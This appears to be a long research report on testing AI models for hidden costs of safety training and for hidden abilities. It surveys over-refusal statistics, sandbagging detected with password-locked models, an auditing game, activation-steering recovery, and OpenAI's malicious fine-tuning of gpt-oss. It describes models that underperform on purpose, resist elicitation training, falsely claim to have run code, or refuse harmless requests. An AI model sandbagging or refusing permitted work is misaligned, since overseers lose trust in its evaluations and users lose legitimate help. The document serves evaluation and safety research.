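DirectRefusal lowered average accuracy by 31 points and SafeChain by 7. The SafeChain figure is less certain than it looks, because its fall from 40% to 30% on AIME24 is a difference of only three problems out of 30. The two drops are also not comparable, since DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers and SafeChain only halved them. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, avoids this problem by defining the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target. Nobody knows how far accuracy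 would have fallen if Huang and colleagues had trained with SafeChain until only 1% of answers were harmful.

Safety training can weaken a model's reasoning without making it safer. Training another reasoning model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by 8 points, while harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The same training lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only 1 point, or two questions out of 198, and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, so Huang and colleagues suspected that training on familiar text does less damage.

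Xie, Huang and colleagues tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the safety examples in its own words, then trained it on them. With the original DirectRefusal data, the model's average on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten data it fell to 48.7%, and the average safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. About three quarters of the loss therefore came from how the examples were written rather than from teaching the model to refuse. But with another dataset, STAR-1, rewriting recovered only 3 of the 17 points lost.

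Some of the measured loss may come from misformatted or unfinished answers rather than weaker reasoning. One version of s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would score around 10%. It was probably failing to give a final answer in the expected form or within the 5,000-token output limit. Such failures still make the model less useful, but they may be much easier to fix than lost reasoning ability.

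Safety measurements can also be misleading, because a model that has lost ability can look as though it has lost its safety training too. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on multiple-choice questions until some of them answered even harmful requests with a single letter. An automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

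None of these experiments fine-tunes the same model on 1,000 harmless examples with the same short, fixed reasoning, which would be a very useful control. If a model trained this way also lost 31 points, the loss would come from careless fine-tuning and have little to do with safety.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A validator can count refusals without a challenger, as long as the prompts are harmless. Refusal rates are low on ordinary traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that three open models refused 2.3% to 4.3% of 100,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and answered about 94%. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so the share of wrongful refusals is probably smaller.

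Refusal rates are much higher on harmless prompts that look dangerous. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several recent models on two benchmarks of such prompts. The models refused at most 2.8% of prompts in the older benchmark, XSTest, but 15% to 45% in the newer one, FalseReject. Counting refusals by searching for stock phrases was inaccurate. This method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from a judge that read the answers, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. It undercounted refusals by Claude Opus 5, giving 7.0% compared with the judge's 11.5%.

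The same study shows why a validator needs to know which constraint caused a refusal. On OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of harmless prompts, Anthropic's input classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The classifier caused nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusals, and retraining the model would not have removed those.

Refusals affect biology more than most fields. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differ only in the target protein, which ranges from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Models refused outright in about 20% of responses to the harmless versions and refused more softly in another 18%. A single refusal can stop an entire multi-step automated pipeline.

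Auditors need a helpful-only challenger to find out how much a user lost when a model refused a task. The refusal blocked useful work if the challenger can do the task, but the user lost little if it tries and fails. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar question without a second model. It compares 26 models' answers to survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa with the answers of people who live there. Whenever a model refused, the study used the probabilities the model gave to each point on the answer scale. On 29 sensitive questions, the answers inferred from these probabilities were slightly closer to the survey results than the answers the models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). The probabilities are only reliable in aggregate, but they suggest that the refusals withheld usable knowledge.

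Zahraei and colleagues also followed one open model, OLMo-3 32B, through three stages of post-training. It refused 9% of the sensitive questions after the first stage, 19% after the second and 36% after the last. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there, so a test that scored only those answers would have shown no decline in performance.

### Vaguer answers

Vagueness is the least studied of the three drawbacks of safety training. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT wrote that the result couldn't be predicted accurately, then listed factors and possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their raters had rewarded humility and that the reward model had learned to favour hedging. In *RefusalBench*, half of the frontier models gave hedged, partial help with the most sensitive tasks, and a count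 of refusals would not include those responses.

A challenger can help to measure vagueness if the test grades truth and usefulness separately. The InstructGPT results include one such test, TruthfulQA, which measures how many answers are true and how many are both true and informative. The difference is the share of answers that are true but uninformative. For the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3, that share was 20% when the prompt instructed the model to say "I have no comment" unless it was certain. After RLHF without pretraining text, it was 74%. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the same RLHF model's share was only about 1%. So the training had mostly made the model more likely to follow an instruction to be cautious, and the measured vagueness depended almost entirely on the prompt.

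Most tasks have no such answer key. For these, the validator needs experts to compare answers from the production model and the challenger without knowing which model wrote which. Answer length is a poor substitute for expert judgment because a hedged answer can be longer than a direct one.

### The choice of reference

Researchers define the tax against different baselines. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the safe model's score from that of the pretrained model. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) subtracts it from the score of the reasoning model just before safety training, and counts the tax as zero if the score did not fall. In Huang and colleagues' results, s1.1-32B scored 51.5% on GPQA after SafeChain training, and the tax can range from 7 points to minus 11 depending on the baseline.

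| Reference model | Its GPQA score | Tax, in points |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B just before safety training | 58.6% | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, before safety training | 55.6% | 4.0 |
| LIMO32B, before safety training | 49.5% | −2.0 |
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.4% | −11.1 |

Only the comparison with s1.1-32B isolates the effect of safety training. Qwen-32B-instruct also lacks the reasoning training, so in that comparison, gains from reasoning training look like gains from safety training.

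A pretrained base model makes this problem worse because it has had no post-training. It continues text and often doesn't answer questions. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time on prompts from OpenAI's customers. By that measure, post-training greatly improved the model, though RLHF without pretraining text mixed in lowered the SQuADv2 score by 18 points.

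Comparing a model with its helpful-only version comes closest to answering the validator's question, because the helpful-only version has had the rest of the post-training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. The researchers filtered safety-related queries and refusals out of the post-training data, then trained the model against a reward model to answer every query. Because of this added training, the two models differ in more than the safety constraint, and the helpful-only version may have defects of its own.

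A rival's model is the easiest reference to get, though the hardest to interpret. In *RefusalBench*, outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models given identical prompts, so a developer could make its own model look permissive or strict by choosing what to compare it with. The rival also has its own training data, filters and constraints. Some of the most permissive models barely distinguished between safe and dangerous work, and three of the 19 failed to refuse even the prompts that Weidener and colleagues wrote to be refused.

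### Negative taxes and misleading averages

A negative tax, meaning that a model scores higher than its base model, is common because post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and many tests reward that. Model size also seems to matter. Canale's review of earlier work reports that RLHF reduced the abilities of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved those of 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on tests without solved examples.

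A negative tax measured against a helpful-only sibling would be more surprising. Safety training might have taught the model something useful, such as checking its answer before giving it, much as a monotonicity constraint can stop a credit model from fitting noise. But the validator should first rule out chance and damage to the challenger as explanations.

Averages can hide a loss in either case. On a set of exams, the pretrained GPT-4 averaged 73.7% and the post-trained version 74.0%. The score on the SAT mathematics exam fell from 91.4% to 86.2%, but gains on other exams made up for it. If the pretrained model had been able to hold a conversation, it would have been the better choice for a student who only wanted help with mathematics.

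Filters can concentrate the loss even more. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when independent companies tested it in mid-2026. Artificial Analysis saw this happen on about 8% of the tasks in its general index and counted the older model's answers in the score. If those answers were on average 10 points worse, the index would fall by less than one point. But Vals AI, another tester, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions in biology and cybersecurity, so a biologist can learn almost nothing about the loss from the general index. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure, so readers can see the filter's effect.

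### Is safety training nearly free?

The best evidence that safety training need not reduce other abilities much comes from training runs that mixed safety examples with other data. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduces an open family of models, reports that leaving the safety data out of the first stage of post-training changed safety scores but left most other skills about the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect on general abilities from adding texts about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data. Both experiments include a matched model for comparison, but neither covers everything a commercial developer does to make a model safe.

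The evidence that safety training greatly reduces a model's abilities comes mainly from cases where it is done last and on its own. Huang and colleagues call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable when training is done in this sequence. Their DirectRefusal run took ten minutes on eight processors and included no mathematics or science to maintain those skills. It is a fair test of hurriedly adding refusals to a finished open model, but weak evidence about a developer that trains for safety and reasoning together. Other methods can also limit the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues, who found that RLHF hurt translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that merging models reduced the damage best. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that having reasoning models generate their own safety examples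 preserved their reasoning.

The survey nevertheless defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, concludes that the studies measure different things and don't justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The *Tulu 3* result supports that conclusion. The loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks now looks small when developers mix the training well and large when they don't.

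Safety-trained models still refuse too many requests in a few fields. Model size alone doesn't seem to explain this. Among 17 models of known size, Zahraei and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and how much more often a model refused sensitive questions than harmless ones. GPT-5 refused both kinds at almost the same rate and also gave the most accurate answers to the sensitive questions. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A developer can always lower the refusal rate by accepting more harmful answers, so a low rate is good only if the model still refuses what it should.

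## Test models with deliberately hidden abilities

A helpful-only challenger can miss a hidden ability, because removing a model's refusals may not stop it from sandbagging. The validator can instead fine-tune a copy of the suspect model on the task and use it as the challenger, comparing its score with the original's. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists two common ways to draw out an ability, prompting a helpful-only model and fine-tuning on the specific task.

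To test whether fine-tuning can bring out a hidden ability, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. Otherwise, a low score after fine-tuning could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the training failed to bring it out. They therefore hide an ability themselves in a password-locked model, which shows the ability only when the prompt contains a password, and try to recover it by fine-tuning without the password. The model's score with the password shows that the ability is still there and how strong it is.

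### The recovery fraction

The usual measure of success is the share of the hidden performance that a method recovers:

$$R = \frac{\text{elicited score} - \text{locked score}}{\text{unlocked score} - \text{locked score}}$$

Suppose a locked model solves 30 of 100 problems without the password and 70 with it. A validator who doesn't have the password fine-tunes the model, which then solves 60. The recovery fraction is (60 − 30)/(70 − 30), or 75%. If the fine-tuned model solved 25, the fraction would be −12.5%, because the training would have made the model worse. If it solved 78, the fraction would be 120%, and at least some of the gain would have come from something other than undoing the lock.

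The fraction is unreliable when the hidden gap is small. An error of 3 problems in the elicited score changes the fraction by 7.5 percentage points in this example, but would change it by 30 points if the password raised the score by only 10 problems. Auditors also can't calculate the fraction for a real suspect model, because they don't know its unlocked score. It measures how well an elicitation method works on models built for the purpose.

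### Unlocking a model with one demonstration

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of test in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt doesn't count if it supplies the ability itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary when the task is to translate French words. The ability is hidden from an auditor who doesn't know a prompt that works.

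For the programming test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write good solutions when the prompt contained the password and otherwise to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. Most of the training prompts paired with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that only the right one would unlock good solutions. They then fine-tuned the locked model, without the password, on correct solutions written by GPT-4. They ran similar experiments on competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

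On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because each example has a one-letter answer and so carries little information. Fine-tuning brought the models close to their unlocked scores on every task except explaining bugs, where they stayed well below those scores regardless of the number of demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because the model couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.

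The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below its own unlocked score. This is a problem when auditing a model that may be better than the available experts, because nobody can write demonstrations as good as the hidden ability.

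A validator who can't write good answers may still be able to recognise them and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct ones. This often worked too, but it requires the locked model to get some answers right. The models that imitated Pythia-1B on mathematics rarely did, so there were few correct answers to reward and the training recovered much less.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning with less resource-intensive methods. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that Hofstätter and colleagues could recover hidden abilities with both prompting and fine-tuning, but that only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations as it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended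 fine-tuning. They also built a harder test model by adding circuit-breaking, training that disrupts the model's internal representations when the password is missing.

### Telling sandbaggers from honest models

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew that the models were locked. An auditor doesn't know this, and may miss a locked model or wrongly flag one with no hidden abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested for both errors in a contest organised by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers, and a blue team had to work out which they were. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant under McNemar's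 test.

The red team trained both sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cedar imitated it on most tasks, and Oak only on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking exercises. The red team also gave two of the honest models odd habits that might look suspicious. The blue team could compare every model with an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which it knew to be honest. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, change prompts and examine activations. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probability the blue team gave that each model was sandbagging.

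| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, padded copy of the reference model | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team judged only Oak correctly. It falsely accused all three honest models and named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. With training, it judged Cedar and Maple correctly but still accused the other two honest models and wrongly cleared Oak. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 of the five right on average.

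The false alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary audits, since the red team designed some of the honest models to look like sandbaggers. In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team flagged none of the honest ones. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that the blue team exaggerated its probabilities, because it could win only by giving every sandbagger a probability of at least 90%. There were also too few models to estimate an error rate.

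The blue team's error on Yew is harder to excuse. The red team had made Yew by adding layers to the reference model that had no effect on its behavior, so that it appeared to have more parameters. The blue team was in effect comparing a model with itself, as in a null test, and was 95% sure that one copy was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think this happened because the blue team assumed that the suspect models were more capable than the reference, and became suspicious when one wasn't.

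Much of the blue team's early evidence came from trying different prompts and looking for surprising improvements. But honest models also improved, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task, and two of them improved more than Cedar did. Transcripts were no more reliable, since Cedar's mistakes looked like those of the weaker model it imitated, and an automated reviewer found Baobab's score of 49.9% on one test suspiciously close to half. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, did show signs of deception in Cedar. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

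Training worked much better. For each task, the blue team fine-tuned the model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem. This raised Cedar's scores above its unlocked scores. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises, but when the researchers trained it on them after the game, its score rose by about 35 points.

However, the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the recovery fraction was about 270%. A validator without the password could have concluded that Oak was hiding almost three times as much ability as it was. The same training also improved honest models, raising Baobab's score by 10 points on GPQA and the reference model's by 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The smallest gap that counted as sandbagging was also 10 points, so a gain of that size could not distinguish sandbagging models from honest ones.

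The blue team also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which is roughly how a developer turns a production model into a helpful-only one. Refusals dropped to almost zero, but no model's test scores improved, and most fell. A challenger made this way would have missed both sandbaggers. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities with anti-refusal training, but their training data was often much closer to the tests.

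Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the test task to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. This makes sense for a developer who only needs a safe estimate of what the model can do, but it doesn't show an auditor whether the model was deceiving its testers, since an honest model might improve just as much.

### Editing activations instead of weights

Le and colleagues returned to activation steering in August 2026 and got it to work on most of the models they tried. Their method, reference-grafting, needs a sample of the model's activations when it answers honestly and another when it sandbags. They ran each locked model on about 40 questions with and without the password, averaged the activations in each condition, and took the difference between the averages. At a given layer, this difference defines a direction $v$ of length one. The method then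 replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^\star v$$

Here $h^\top v$ is the activation's current position along the direction, and $t^\star$ is its average position when the model answers honestly. The edit replaces the first with the second and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It adds no information about the particular question. Le and colleagues applied the edit at five layers, which they chose by checking which edits brought the locked model's answer probabilities closest to the honest ones.

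They tested the method on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using school science questions that they had not used to fit the edit. It recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance, about the same as fine-tuning. Four of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Hidden gap | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Setting the position to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80 points | 98% | 102% | 34% |
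| Llama-3-8B | 82 points | 96% | 92% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98 points | 94% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 96 points | 100% | 100% | 101% |

Two controls support the result. Edits along a random direction recovered almost none of the hidden ability, so disturbing the model was not enough to recover it. Grafting also did not reduce the model's accuracy when the password was given.

The last column helps explain why earlier attempts at steering failed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average position was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the position about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero covers only 29% of that distance, so it usually leaves the model locked. A small push in the right direction also stops too early.

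The scores alone don't give a fair comparison between grafting and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needed correct answers but not the password, whereas grafting used honest activations obtained by running the model with the password. An auditor wouldn't have the password and would need another way to get those activations. Le and colleagues call this the hard part, and their attempt to do it recovered only about 28% of the hidden performance on questions about hazardous knowledge.

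An auditor needs only a few honest samples, though. Two pairs of honest and sandbagged runs recovered 97% of the gap in two models. The samples can also come from a different subject. A direction fitted to school science questions recovered about 90% of the hidden performance on hazardous questions. But the samples must involve the same kind of sandbagging. A direction taken from models told to answer wrongly recovered almost nothing from models fine-tuned to do so.

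In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found another internal edit with a similar requirement. They compared activity inside four models when prompts encouraged honest answers and when they encouraged wrong ones. They then switched off the attention heads (components that move information between words) whose connections changed most. This recovered more accuracy than switching off the same number of random heads, and lowered the honest version's accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

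Grafting failed on Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken model, where it recovered −11% of the gap. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, although the password still brought out nearly the full ability. A failed fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent, even in tests where researchers hid the ability themselves.

The scoring method also affected the measured recovery. On the circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, grafting appeared to recover 89% when the researchers checked only which answer letter the model rated most likely. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery was 35% counting only coherent answers. A validator who wants to know what someone could do with a model should therefore check the text it writes.

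### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Oak's extra 22 points illustrate the main difficulty with using a fine-tuned model as a challenger, which is that fine-tuning can either reveal an ability the model already had or teach it a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes already accessible behaviour more likely from training that expands what a model can reach. Supervised fine-tuning can do either, since good enough demonstrations may teach the model behaviour it would never have produced by itself.

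Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it hardly matters for estimating misuse risk, because attackers can fine-tune too. OpenAI fine-tuned its open gpt-oss models for this purpose in 2025. But a validator who wants to claim that the production model had a hidden ability has to rule out the possibility that fine-tuning taught it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, and that both can improve with more data. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs on the way:

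$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

The loss $\ell_i$ measures, in bits, how badly the model predicts the answer to training example $i$ just before training on it. $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new questions. The excess description length (EDL) is therefore the total loss during training minus the loss the finished model would be expected to have on the same number of new questions.

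Suppose two models train on 100 questions with four options each. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and end at 0.2 bits, which means they give the right answer a probability of about 87%. One model already knew the material and drops to 0.2 bits after a single example. Its total loss is 2 + 99 × 0.2 = 21.8 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.2 = 20 gives an EDL of 1.8 bits. The other improves steadily over all 100 questions, with an average loss of 1.1 bits, so its EDL is 110 − 20 = 90 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to absorb fifty times as much information.

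*Bits That Count* (2026) reports this pattern in real models. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limited the number of trained parameters instead of the data. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. That few parameters can hardly store a new skill, but changing them may be enough to activate one the model already has.

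The simplest control is to use very few examples. One correct program teaches a model little about programming, so if it restores most of the coding score, the model probably already knew how to program. But one example can sometimes teach the whole task. In the audit game, the tic-tac-toe opponent always made the same replies, so a single demonstration gave the model a sequence of moves that always won. Scores for most models, including honest ones, rose to nearly 100%. The test needs problems whose solutions a model can't copy from the demonstration. A model's score can also rise quickly at first because it learns the expected answer format, which has little to do with ability.

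Training on unrelated examples is less likely to teach a model the skill being tested. After training on one transcript of a science question, Cedar improved by 17 points on the hacking exercises, and the transcript can't have taught it much about hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on demonstrations from one domain often unlocked abilities in others, even when each domain had its own password. However, this control can produce both false positives and false negatives. One programming transcript raised the honest reference model's reasoning score by 10 points, while the unrelated transcripts that the researchers tried on Oak revealed almost none of its hidden hacking ability.

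Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their locked models on the weak model's own answers, which could teach them little. Correctness still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Almost any training can therefore disturb the lock and produce some of the gain from fine-tuning, though this effect was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations. A validator can run the same control on a suspect model. If poor answers produce a large gain, the model must have got its better answers from somewhere other than the fine-tuning data.

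The most useful control is probably a second model known to lack the ability. The validator gives both models the same training and checks whether the suspected model improves faster or further. The two should be otherwise alike, because a generally stronger model may learn faster anyway. For the locked models in these experiments, researchers could use the original model from before the lock. A validator testing a commercial model often has no comparison model that similar, and earlier versions of the commercial model may have the same hidden ability.

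### Fine-tuning only some of the parameters

In November, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built a method around such comparisons in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They looked for hidden behaviours, which a model shows only in certain situations, rather than hidden abilities. They made five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. In each pair, one model misbehaved when the prompt said that nobody would review its answers, for example by failing to mention an obvious danger, and the other never did. The researchers couldn't tell the two apart using ten attacks that changed the prompt or the start of the answer.

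Kane and colleagues then trained each model on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, none of which mentioned a lack of review. They updated only a random fraction of the parameters that fine-tuning would normally change. When they updated 5%, the model with the hidden behaviour picked it up more strongly than the other model in all five pairs. When they updated too few, neither model learned anything. When they updated all of them, the difference largely disappeared, because the training was strong enough to teach the behaviour to a model that had never had it.

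They summarise the result by dividing the behaviour score after limited training by the score after full training. Unlike the recovery fraction, this ratio doesn't subtract the starting score or require knowing the model's true tendency, so it can be calculated for a real suspect model.

They did this for two behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted. Gemma3-27b-it sometimes writes as though it were distressed after several exchanges with a user. Training 15–25% of the parameters brought this out about as strongly as full training did, but this was not true of two comparison models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. With 5% of the parameters trained, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search had found neither of those last two behaviours in the model.

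Another possible explanation for the Qwen comparison is that safety training made angry outbursts and drug recommendations unusually hard to teach. Fabricated code execution would then look hidden only by contrast. This objection applies less to the Gemma result, because the comparison behaviours there were answering in Greek and mentioning birds in nearly every sentence. Gemma learned both more slowly than distress.

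An auditor needs examples of a behaviour before testing for it, so the method can only check for problems the auditor already suspects. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often it would wrongly flag an honest model as dishonest or miss a dishonest one. It would also need separate tests on hidden abilities, where the model may need to produce a correct answer, not just a different style of answer.

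### Would it work on sandbagging that nobody planted?

A method that fails to reveal deliberately hidden abilities is a poor choice for an audit. Success is harder to interpret because it may depend on how the researchers hid the ability. Niyigaba and colleagues distinguish sandbagging that developers induce from sandbagging that a model initiates, and cite earlier work in which models deliberately underperformed in controlled settings without being told to. Models that initiate sandbagging have no password that reveals their full ability, so nobody can calculate a recovery fraction for them in the same way.

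Deliberately hidden abilities may be too easy to find. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password lock can be a simple rule, while a model might withhold an ability for reasons that depend on the situation in complicated ways. They had also trained their models to perform well when given the password, which may have made the good answers unusually easy to recover. To test whether the timing of the lock mattered, they trained very small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the beginning. These models eventually unlocked, but needed two to four times as much data as models locked by later fine-tuning.

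Real sandbagging could be easier to catch in other ways. Cedar and Oak had learned to underperform without reasoning about it first. A model that has to work out when and how to sandbag may do so in its visible reasoning, where a monitor can read it. Taylor and colleagues consider both possibilities and don't claim to know which is more likely.

Le and colleagues tried a somewhat more natural case, though they still chose what the model would hide. They used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for wrong answers when the prompt contained a cue suggesting an evaluation, and for right answers otherwise. The model scored 85% without the cue and 4% with it, and grafting recovered about 99% of the difference. When they trained models to sandbag while writing longer answers, grafting failed in three of four usable runs.

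Other researchers are working on test models whose hidden abilities are harder to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that prompting and further training unlock password-locked models too easily. It proposes that a good test model should keep withholding its ability under both methods, and should underperform only where its overseer would fail to notice. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, showed that some models can learn to resist training meant to draw out their abilities, though fine-tuning on ordinary worked examples quickly recovered the hidden abilities.

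Validators can make their own tests more realistic by hiding an ability in a copy of the model they are auditing. One team would lock an ability similar to the one they suspect the model of hiding, and another would run the full elicitation procedure without knowing which copy was locked. If the procedure recovered only 40% of the locked ability, a low score from the real model would provide very little reassurance. Even if it recovered 100%, the validator would still have to assume that any sandbagging that arose naturally was no harder to undo than the lock.

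## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss in 2025

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away and run the result in private. Some users will do this, so the developer needs to know before release what an unrestricted version can do.

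OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, a measure that no longer applies once someone modifies the model.

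### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data, good reinforcement learning infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker with the system it used to train its own reasoning models.

OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. This produced an ordinary helpful-only model, which refused almost nothing and kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. OpenAI then trained two specialised versions. The biology version trained on public and in-house biology data and learned to use a web browser while answering. The cyber version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string, using a terminal and a browser with solution sites blocked.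 Some of this training may have taught new skills instead of revealing existing ones, but an attacker could do either.

OpenAI compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its Preparedness Framework treats a capability as a serious danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 for the biology tests and the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time, for the cyber tests.

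### Biology scores

The paper shows most of its scores as charts. Papernotes' online summary, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, lists the values below. The expert figures come from OpenAI. All numbers are percentages.

| Test | Original gpt-oss | Refusals removed | Plus browsing | Plus biology training | Best other open model | o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
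| Long questions on biological threats | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 20 |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

On tacit knowledge, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 according to Wallace and colleagues and about one point lower according to Papernotes, a difference too small to matter.

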